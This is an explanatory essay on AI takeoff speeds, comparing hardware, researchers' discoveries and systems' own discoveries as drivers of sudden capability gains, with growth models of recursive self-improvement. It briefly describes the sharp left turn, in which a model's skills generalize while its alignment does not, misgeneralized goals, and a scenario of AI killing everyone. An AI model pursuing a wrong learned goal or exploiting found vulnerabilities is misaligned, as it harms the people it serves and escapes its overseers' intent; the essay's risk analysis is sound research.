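# Sharp left turn and recursive self-improvement: do fast AI capability gains come from hardware or from discoveries?

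## What could make AI capabilities rise suddenly?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly for more than a decade. Many people who study its risks expect a period of much faster improvement, but they disagree about what will cause it. Some think it will come from hardware, meaning more chips, faster chips, or existing chips that better software can suddenly use. Others think it will come from discoveries, made either by the researchers who design the next system or by a system itself as it trains and works.

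Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. Nate Soares, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "sharp left turn" for an event in which a system's abilities start to work far outside its training but its tendency to do what people intend does not.

### How a model gets its abilities

Nearly every current AI system is built around a neural network, a program made of layers of small calculating units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples. The trained model's abilities lie in its weights, and programmers do not write them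 by hand.

This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In post-training, developers then train the model further on smaller, chosen sets of examples, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human judgements or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

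Running a trained model is called inference. The chips use the model's weights to compute an answer to a user's request, and the weights normally don't change. Each running copy takes up chip time, so a company with a fixed number of chips can run many copies briefly or fewer copies for longer.

Compute is the amount of calculation available, though people in the field also use the word for the chips themselves. Training compute is used to make a model, inference compute to run it, and experimental compute to test ideas, usually at small scale, before a large training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability or work a system gets from a fixed amount of compute. If a new training method reaches last year's performance with half the calculation, algorithmic efficiency has doubled, which for that task is about as useful to the developer as having twice as many chips. One such method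 is distillation, in which a small "student" model trains on the outputs of a larger "teacher" and gains much of its skill with less compute.

A system's capabilities are the tasks it can do when it tries. A system is aligned if it pursues what its developers or users intend. For example, finding security holes in software is a capability, but whether a model reports the holes to the software's owner or exploits them is a matter of alignment.

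Both are useful only if they generalize, or carry over to cases that the training did not include. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a model that has trained on enough 19th-century romantic poetry can recognize an unfamiliar poem in that style and write a new one. Generalizing is harder under distribution shift, when a system meets situations that differ from those it trained on. Some systems then stop working. Others keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal, because the goal they learned fitted all the training examples but differs from the intended one under new conditions. Observers may be unable to tell the two goals apart during training.

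### Fast progress and sudden jumps

People often confuse fast AI progress with discontinuous progress, which is a jump far above the previous trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the old pace would have produced the same improvement. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks.)

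Suppose a score for AI systems doubles every year, and then one new system scores eight times higher than the one before it. That jump equals three doublings, or three years of ordinary progress. Now suppose instead that there is no jump, but each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes twelve months, the second takes six and the third takes three, so the score rises eightfold in 21 months even though each new system is only a little better than the one before it.

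The second pattern is hyperbolic growth, *y* = *c* / (*T* − *t*), where *t* is the current time, *T* is a fixed date and *c* is a constant. Whenever the time left until *T* halves, *y* doubles. In the example, *T* is month 24, when the formula makes the score infinite. No real score can become infinite, so the curve must bend at some point, but it can rise very far first, and people may not have time to react even though the growth is smooth.

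*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses a somewhat wider definition, which also counts a sudden step in the rate of progress, even if capability itself never jumps. The essay also points out that whether a change looks discontinuous depends on which past trend one extends. World output over the last 10,000 years, including the industrial revolution, roughly fits a hyperbola, but the industrial revolution was a sudden break from the trend of the centuries just before it. AI Impacts acknowledges that it relies on judgement to choose the trend.

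Technologies mostly improve without large jumps, and the essay's explanation is plausible. A technology is usually a bundle of many small inventions, and it works tolerably well without some of them. Each invention may go from useless to useful abruptly, but their combined effect looks gradual. The arquebus, an early gun from the 15th century, hit harder than a crossbow and was easier to use, but it was slower and less accurate. Muskets and rifles came later.

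The exceptions have two explanations, neglect and thresholds. Few people worked on powered flight before the Wright brothers, so one small team could make several breakthroughs in a row, and there is little middle ground between flying and not flying. Nuclear weapons arrived abruptly despite an enormous effort to build them, because a fission chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. Neglect is unlikely to explain a sudden jump in AI, given how much money and how many people are now devoted to it. Anyone who predicts a discontinuity therefore needs a reason to think that AI has such a threshold, or that one missing idea would supply most of the gain. AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a large jump convincing, though it treats the question as open.

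### Christiano's smooth road to an explosion

In the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, argued that AI would have a "slow takeoff". Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. By "slow", he meant that world output would double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year.

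"Slow" is a poor label for Christiano's scenario, because the economy would be growing faster than any large economy ever has, and its growth would still be speeding up. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts the current doubling time of world output at about 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%.

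He reasoned that AI would follow the usual pattern of technology, with weaker versions arriving before stronger ones. He expected AI that could make the economy grow by half in a year to arrive years before AI that could double it. Similarly, systems that speed up AI research a little would come before systems that speed it up a lot, so research would accelerate well before human-level AI and make it arrive earlier. On this view, there are many early warning signs, but the whole process finishes sooner.

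Christiano considers an intelligence explosion "very likely", according to AISafety.info, an educational site on AI risk. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to keep progress accelerating for some time. The idea comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described machines that design ever better machines. Christiano has said that the dispute within the field is about the years before human-level AI, and that nearly everyone in it expects very rapid progress afterwards.

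Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a sudden takeoff, answered Paul Christiano in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He argued that breakthroughs have precursors, but that these need not have a proportionate share of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago became self-sustaining, the pile was almost self-sustaining but useless as a source of power. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, contained few new techniques and yet broke the trend in playing strength. Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth to stay near 5% a year, with no intermediate boom, until an AI killed everybody.

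These examples show that gradual inputs do not always produce gradual results, but they do not establish that general capability has a threshold like a reactor's, and AlphaGo is a single game. Yudkowsky's argument about the economic test is stronger. Regulation and slow adoption limit AI's effect on economic output, so capability could rise smoothly through most of its range before growth changed much, and Christiano's four-year doubling of output might never happen. The failure of that forecast would then be weak evidence about whether capability had jumped. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three at the time of their debate, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

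Paul Christiano has since become more alarmed about how fast AI could advance. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, reproduced in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he predicted much faster capability gains within a year or two as AI takes over AI research. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that his odds of a sustained acceleration had risen from one half to about two thirds in two months, on evidence he rated as weak. In an interview summarised in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), he said that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled over the previous six to twelve months. In the same interview, he gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers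 do not slow down.

None of this requires a discontinuity. A pace that doubles within a year may have risen month by month or jumped all at once, and comparing two averages cannot show which happened. Christiano also said in the interview that the transition is unlikely to look "smooth", but he seems to have meant "orderly" rather than "staying on a curve".

### Three places to look for the driver

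Hardware is one possible cause of a rise in AI capabilities, whether smooth or sudden. A developer can train the same kind of model with ten times the compute and get a better one. Bengio and colleagues attribute most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs.

Researchers can also build a discovery into the next system, as they did with reasoning models. They found that models solve harder problems when they are trained to write out intermediate steps and given more time to do so before answering. By 2025, these models were solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, at gold-medal level. Whether a person or an AI makes such a discovery, somebody has to build and train a new system that uses it before the gain appears.

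The remaining possibility is that a system makes the discovery itself, either during training or after people start using it. This happens on a small scale in every training run. An image model learns to detect faces without being programmed to do so; its early layers come to pick out edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces and objects. People worry that a system will discover general problem-solving methods that work even in fields its training never covered. After training, an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) might also work out a better way of doing its job and save it in notes for use in later runs, with no change to its weights.

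Real advances combine hardware and discoveries. Reasoning models needed a method that researchers devised, but the models also had to learn by trial which steps lead to right answers, and they use more compute in both training and use. Calling an advance hardware-driven or discovery-driven is therefore a claim about its main cause. One can test that claim by asking what would have happened with the new chips and the old method, or with the new method and the old chips. If the gain disappears in both cases, it makes more sense to ask which of the two changed shortly before capability did.

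### Why the two debates do not line up

Hardware and discoveries are possible causes of a capability gain. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which gains lead to further gains, and a sharp left turn is a pattern in how capabilities and alignment generalize. The two causes therefore don't correspond one-to-one with recursive self-improvement and a sharp left turn.

Christiano describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems designing, training and deploying more capable successors, in the account of BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). Nothing in that fixes the route. AI can design a better chip, on which the next AI trains, or it can write a better training algorithm for the chips that exist. Each kind of driver can act with such a loop or without one:

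| Driver | Without a feedback loop | With a feedback loop |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A company opens a much larger data centre | AI designs better chips, which train an AI that is better at chip design |
| Researchers' discoveries | A human team finds a better training method | AI researchers find a method that produces better AI researchers |
| The system's own discoveries | A model picks up a general problem-solving method in training | A system learns ways of learning, which speed up its later learning |

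AI capabilities can rise quickly without recursive self-improvement. In a 2017 passage quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, Yudkowsky looked back on his early writing about self-improving AI and called self-improvement only one input into the wider question of how capability grows. His example was Go, where playing strength had risen sharply without any self-improving system. AISafety.info reports that he now thinks ordinary work by human developers may produce big enough leaps in capability before self-improvement does. Recursive self-improvement can also start gradually, with AI saving researchers a few hours a week.

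In a sharp left turn, a system's skills carry over to new fields but its alignment does not. This definition doesn't specify a cause, and AISafety.info points out that recursive self-improvement isn't required. Any of the drivers of capability gains could in principle cause one. A larger training run might make the skills of a familiar design carry over to new fields. A new training method might do the same on existing hardware, whether people or an AI invented it, and so might a way of thinking that the system discovered by itself.

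## How could more or faster hardware cause a jump?

The world's supply of AI chips grows fairly smoothly, because companies order chips months ahead and factories deliver them in batches. Anyone who expects hardware to cause a sudden gain in capability therefore has to explain how a smooth input could have an abrupt effect. Existing chips might suddenly become far more useful, or fast AI systems might design even faster ones. AI might also speed up the design and manufacture of chips, or a familiar training method might cross a threshold as developers apply more compute to it.

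### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang exists when there is more hardware than current software can use well. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this a "computing overhang" in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). In their scenario, chips keep getting cheaper while the algorithms for general intelligence prove very hard to find. By the time somebody finds them, there is so much cheap computing power that AIs could soon outnumber people. In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2014), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy wrote of thousands or millions of AIs, possibly thinking much faster than humans, and added that an improvement to one AI could spread to the rest by copying. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) likewise describes human-level software arriving when there is already enough hardware to run vast numbers of copies very fast.

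We can estimate the number of copies from figures in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI calculated how much text the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. At the end of 2025 there were about 3.4 million of these chips, which provided roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI measured output in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assumed that each user wants at least 35 tokens per second.

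Now suppose that a laboratory discovers a program that matches a skilled person and costs as much to run as Kimi K2.6. Dividing the total output by 35 gives the largest number of copies that could run at once:

| Tokens each copy reads before writing 1,000 | Output of all the chips, tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
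| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The last row is the most relevant to a program that carries out long projects, because such a program has to keep track of a lot of earlier work. Even so, 14 million skilled workers who never sleep would greatly expand any research field.

Tom Davidson, who models AI takeoff, used a different method in 2023. In one of his examples, a human-level program needs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a theoretical peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵, so each copy of the program would need five H100s. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, enough for about three million copies.

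The estimates differ so much because nobody knows how much compute a human-level program would need. If it needed a thousand times as much as Kimi K2.6, the number of copies would fall from 14 million to 14,000, which is fewer than the 20,000 researchers Davidson assumed were already working on AI software.

An overhang has no effect until a discovery lets people use it. After the discovery, the available hardware *H* can run *H* / *c* copies of the AI, where *c* is the hardware one copy needs. As a first approximation, the amount of hardware determines the size of the jump, and the discovery determines when it happens. The later the discovery comes, the more copies appear at once, which is why some people worry that a pause in AI development would build up an overhang. But *c* also depends on the discovery. The first version might be so inefficient that a few copies need most of the world's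 chips, and the large gain would come later, when researchers reduced *c*.

Today's chips are scarce and already in use, unlike the abundant, cheap computing power Muehlhauser and Salamon imagined. Epoch AI put demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second in May 2026. Demand was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to meet it was growing 3.4-fold. A new program would therefore have to take chips from existing users. A company could reassign its own chips quickly, but it would have to outbid others for theirs, and Epoch AI reports that much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories. The first jump would thus be limited mainly by how many chips one company controls.

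Existing chips also have less unused potential than they would if general-purpose AI did not exist yet. Successive models have made better use of them, so a new discovery would add only the difference between what the chips do now and what they could do with the new program.

One kind of overhang could arise even without idle chips, because training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. In Davidson's example, a developer uses 10³² calculations over four months, or about 10⁷ seconds, to train a human-level AI, which requires a computer that does about 10²⁵ calculations per second. If each copy of the AI needs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, a tenth of that computer can run 100 million copies.

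That computer would be about 3,000 times as powerful as Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest known AI data centre, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. By the same calculation, all of Colossus 2 could run 300,000 copies. This is still many more than any AI company's research staff, so the mechanism would work without Davidson's very large training run, provided that one training run produced a big improvement. If the previous model could already do nearly the same work, thousands of copies of it would be running before the new one arrived.

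### Faster machines that design faster machines

An AI on a faster computer thinks faster. If its job is to design faster computers, it finishes the next one sooner, and an AI running on that computer thinks faster still. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, made this argument in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), and Yudkowsky gave a simple numerical version in 1996.

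Suppose that designers need two years of thinking to double the speed of computers, and that AIs as good as the human designers take over the work. The AIs think at human speed at first, so the first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast and fit two years of thinking into one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after it takes three, and the total is

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

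After *n* doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. After ten doublings, the computers are 1,024 times faster and about a day and a half of the four years remains. This is hyperbolic growth, so the growth has to slow before the four years are up.

In this version, human engineers stop contributing as soon as the AIs take over. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, kept them in a model from 1999. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) places both Solomonoff's and Moravec's work in a little-known literature by computer scientists, which used equations to describe how such feedback unfolds over time. Moravec's model comes down to two of them:

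*V* = *e*^*W*

d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*

Here *W* is knowledge of how to build computers and *V* is the computers' speed. In the first equation, each new unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. In the second, knowledge comes from human engineers, whose contribution is fixed at 1, and from computers, whose contribution is *V*. While *V* is small, humans do nearly all the work and speed doubles at regular intervals, as in Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in chips. Later, computers do most of the work. The solution, *V* = 1 / (*e*^−*t* − 1) for negative *t*, goes to infinity as *t* approaches 0.

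If humans alone would double computer speed every two years, then in the model, progress is 10% faster once computers contribute a tenth as much as humans, and speed becomes infinite about seven years later. When computers and humans contribute equally, progress is twice as fast and two years remain. Moravec's refinement makes the start gradual instead of sudden, although the last stretch is just as steep. People who tracked the speed of new computers would see the doubling time shorten years before the end.

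In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguished a speed explosion, in which machines think faster and faster, from what he called an intelligence explosion, in which they think better and better. Either could happen without the other. An AI that thinks like a mediocre engineer but a thousand times faster can do a thousand years of mediocre engineering in a year, and may still miss an idea that a better engineer would have had. Each generation of AI could also be cleverer than the last while taking just as long to build its successor. Chalmers thought the two explosions would work especially well together.

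The premise of doubling every two years is close to the historical rate. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds that performance per chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015, doubling roughly every 18 months. But performance here means calculations per second, and AI chips do many calculations at the same time. A chip that does twice as many per second can serve more copies of a model without making any of them run faster.

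A language model's thinking speed depends heavily on how fast its chips can read memory. The model writes one token at a time, and in Epoch AI's inference calculations the chips must fetch its weights from memory for each token. A rack of 72 GB300 chips can do 50% more calculations per second than a rack of GB200s, but data moves between memory and processors at the same rate in both, so the newer rack does little to speed up a model limited by memory speed. Recent hardware progress has done more to increase the number of copies of a model that can run than to make each copy think faster, and Solomonoff's argument depends on faster thinking.

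Manufacturing is an even bigger obstacle, because factories don't speed up when designers do. If making and installing the new computers adds a fixed six months to each round of the toy model, the rounds take 30 months, 18 months, 12 months, 9 months and so on, but never less than six. Ten doublings then take nine years instead of four, and after that speed doubles about every six months. That would still be very fast, but speed would not become infinite in a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes more generally that there is no vertical rise unless the time for one round shrinks towards zero.

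### Feedback through chip design and production

Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill described two hardware loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought. In one, AI helps to design better chips, which then make AI faster. In the other, AI and robots help to build more factories, manufacturing equipment and power plants to increase chip production. They expected a loop through software alone to be the fastest and the production loop to be the slowest, because construction takes so long.

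AI already does part of the work of designing chips. In 2021, Google researchers described a reinforcement-learning system, later named AlphaChip, that arranges a chip's components in hours. Google has used it for several generations of its own AI chips, though other chip-design researchers disputed whether it beats good commercial software. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes and tests code, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google's engineers adopted the simplification for an upcoming chip. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the AlphaChip work, have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate much more of chip design.

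These contributions are useful, but design is only one stage of producing chips. Once a design is finished, a factory takes months to make the chips. One manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes nearly all leading AI chips. Three companies make most of the fast memory they use, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. According to Epoch AI, output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these suppliers, and memory was perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out that even delivered chips need more time before they are running in a data centre.

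New factories take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a manufacturing process it already ran in Taiwan. AI could shorten the planning and help engineers find defects sooner, but it would need capable robots, and probably faster permits, to shorten construction by much. The production loop is therefore unlikely to cause a jump within months, though over a decade it could matter more than anything else in this section.

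If either loop were already strong, the growth of computing power should be speeding up. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Computing power is still growing fast, but its growth shows no acceleration that a feedback loop would explain.

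Much of the growth comes from higher spending. Since 2023, each dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year. If the total performance sold grew 2.5-fold a year, spending must have grown about 1.7-fold a year. This involves a kind of feedback, because impressive AI attracts investment that pays for more chips. The feedback doesn't require AI to design anything, but it can continue only while investors keep increasing their spending at that rate.

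Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated for Epoch AI that the number of agents all the AI chips sold to date could serve at once rose 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while ordinary computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. According to a report in the Russian technology press, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the calculation assumes an agent with 262,000 tokens of earlier work in memory, which reads or writes about 1,000 more at each request. That makes memory and the connections between chips important, and by this measure one GB300 is worth eight of the older H200s.

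Much of that year's gain therefore came from better chip design, which resulted from many discoveries by engineers. Changes in memory, connections and number formats made the chips about 1.8 times better for agents than their raw calculating power would suggest (4.6 divided by 2.6). Such a large gain may not happen again soon, since the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, should multiply each chip's agent capacity by about 2.2 instead of eight. The estimates also describe potential output. When Epoch AI checked them against a newer model, Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved only about half the calculated output.

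Designers have also used up one of the easiest sources of improvement. Halving the number of bits used for each value roughly doubles a chip's speed, and common AI formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to eight or four. An AI that designs chips would have to find its gains in denser circuits or better layouts.

### The same method on more compute

Capability might also jump if a familiar training method crosses a threshold as its compute grows, even without an overhang, faster thinking or a loop through chip factories. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) presents the most detailed model of this kind. It ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and assumes that a system with more effective compute can do more of the world's work.

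Davidson then estimated, from thin evidence, how much more effective compute it takes to go from an AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to one that could do all of them. If the difference is like that between a less able and a more able person, brain size suggests a factor below ten. But language models already did some things well and others badly, which suggests that covering the full range of jobs would take a larger increase. Davidson's estimate ranged from tenfold to a billionfold, with the most weight near 10,000-fold.

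The width of this gap determines whether steady growth looks like a jump. If training compute grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with chip sales, and nothing else changed, it would cross a tenfold gap in two and a half years. A 10,000-fold gap would take ten years and a billionfold gap nearly 23.

Davidson's central estimate was still about three years. In his model, investors put in much more money once AI looks valuable, developers devote more of their hardware to the largest training runs, algorithms improve, and AI takes over a growing share of the research. Most of the steepest progress comes from software, so hardware is not the main driver of the sudden part, even in a model that measures everything in compute. Davidson expected the great surge of investment around 2034, which now looks too late.

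The largest data centres have grown faster than chip sales. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. At that pace, closing a 10,000-fold gap would take nearly eight years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) earlier found a doubling time of nine months for the leading machines, and attributed the growth to more chips and better ones.

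A developer could also gain a single large increase by gathering chips now spread across many companies. If the world's stock has kept growing at about 2.6-fold a year since it passed 15 million H100-equivalents, it is now near 40 million, or roughly 25 times the capacity of Colossus 2. That is a rough ceiling on the gain any company or government could get from concentrating existing hardware. A 25-fold increase would cross the narrowest gap that Davidson considered but fall far short of the most likely one.

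More compute also improves accuracy very little, as Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the error requires 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. At 2.5-fold growth a year, that takes about 15 years. On Ord's reading, such scaling laws describe reliable but extremely expensive improvement, and companies have kept up the pace only by spending vastly more.

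This counts strongly against the idea that extra hardware alone quickly makes a model much better at everything. It counts less against thresholds in particular tasks, because a small improvement in accuracy can greatly raise the success rate on a long task. If a job has 100 steps that must all succeed, an agent that fails at 1% of steps finishes the job 37% of the time, and one that fails at 0.5% finishes it 61% of the time. With 500 steps, the same improvement raises the success rate from under 1% to about 8%. An employer may therefore see an agent go from useless to useful while its error rate follows its usual curve.

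For hardware to cause a general jump in this way, many kinds of work would have to become feasible for AI at about the same level of compute. This might happen if one weakness, such as unreliability over long tasks, is holding AI back in all of them. If different weaknesses are holding it back in different kinds of work, they will become feasible at different levels of compute, and total capability will rise gradually even though AI takes over each job quickly.

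## How could AI systems that do AI research speed up their own progress?

A chip factory takes years to build, but a better training method can run on chips that a laboratory already owns. If AI systems find such methods, and each method makes them more productive researchers, progress could keep accelerating without more hardware or more human researchers. This kind of acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion.

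### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

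The definition guarantees that the machine is a better designer than any human, but not how much better the next machine will be. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine designs a successor that is 10% better on some scale, the next improvement is 5%, the one after that is 2.5%, and the gains keep halving. Although every machine improves on its designer, none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object on these grounds to Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It may not if ideas become harder to find, or if one part of the loop slows the rest.

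So the argument needs numbers. AI has to get better at research faster than research gets harder.

### Two opposing forces

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to illustrate how AI researchers could speed up their own progress. In the model, a laboratory's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to double algorithmic efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

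Now suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third takes 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. Progress slows down because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles.

If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, progress speeds up instead of slowing down. The second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half, and the third takes just over a month. The infinite series of doublings fits into eight months. The boundary between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling takes twice as many papers as the last, which would give steady exponential growth.

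### The growth equation

Most recent work on the subject uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *L*^*λ* · *A*^(1 − *β*)

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant that reflects how productive each one is.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. It accounts for the effort wasted when researchers working at the same time try the same idea, and for the difficulty of coordinating large teams. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If it is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its pace.

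The exponent *β* (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If it were 0, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. With *β* at 0.5, the same team's annual percentage gain halves by the time efficiency quadruples. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, gives two examples of gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each is a large improvement that a developer can make only once.

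When *β* is above 0 and the researchers are human, growth continues at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps rising. Jones thought technology had kept advancing because better technology had allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI researchers change the equation because their number depends on *A*. If a laboratory has a fixed amount of compute *C* for running them, doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles how many it can run, so *L* = *C* · *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

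d*A*/d*t* = *δ* · *C*^*λ* · *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

and dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate = *δ* · *C*^*λ* · *A*^(*λ* − *β*)

Each doubling of efficiency now multiplies the growth rate by 2^*λ*, because the workforce is larger, and divides it by 2^*β*, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Growth accelerates if *λ* is larger than *β*. If *λ* is smaller, growth slows down, even though AI does all the research and its workforce keeps growing.

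Here are two cases in which the first doubling takes a year:

| | *λ* = 1, *β* = 0.5 | *λ* = 0.5, *β* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fourth doubling | 4.2 months | 34 months |
| First ten doublings together | 40 months | 75 years |

In the first case, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, so an infinite number of doublings would take about 41 months in total. In the second, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. Both laboratories start at the same speed and would be hard to tell apart after a year.

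For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, *L*^*λ* must grow as fast as *A*^*β*, so *A* must grow *λ*/*β* times as fast as *L*. This ratio, called the returns to research or *r*, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The loop accelerates when *r* is above 1. In the table, *r* is 2 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. In the toy model with *λ* = 1, *r* is about 0.6 if the number of papers triples with each doubling of efficiency, and about 1.7 if it grows by a factor of one and a half.

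Papers define *r* differently, so their values may not be directly comparable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by Toby Ord, uses *r* for the whole exponent, 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both this definition and the more common one give 1 when *λ* equals *β*, but for the table's first case Ord's gives 1.5 and the more common one gives 2.

Ord also shows that the outcome depends heavily on the form of the equation. Because the equation uses powers of *A*, any path that keeps accelerating in this way reaches infinity at a finite date. If d*A*/d*t* were *A* · log *A* instead, growth would still accelerate without end, but *A* would stay finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number rose. A few years of data could not reliably distinguish the two equations, and Ord warns that returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm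 nor rule out an explosion.

### What past research suggests about *r*

Nobody has to wait for automated researchers to estimate *r*, because human researchers have been improving algorithms for decades. One compares how fast efficiency grew with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates for several fields, mostly from Epoch AI's work, with the number of researchers or publications standing in for effort where no better measure existed:

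| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a standard optimisation method) | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision estimate, which ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, the most relevant to advanced AI. The estimate in the last row is much rougher. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives a ratio of about 4. Most of those programmers were not trying to invent better algorithms, so the 7% may be a poor measure of growth in algorithm research.

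Eth and Davidson then raised their estimate of *r* for two reasons. Better training algorithms combine with other gains, such as improved post-training and faster text generation, which might increase *r* by up to a factor of two. Software research also produces new abilities that efficiency figures don't include, and this might double *r* again. Their best guess was between 1 and 4. They lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with a fixed stock of chips, because past researchers had a growing supply of compute for experiments.

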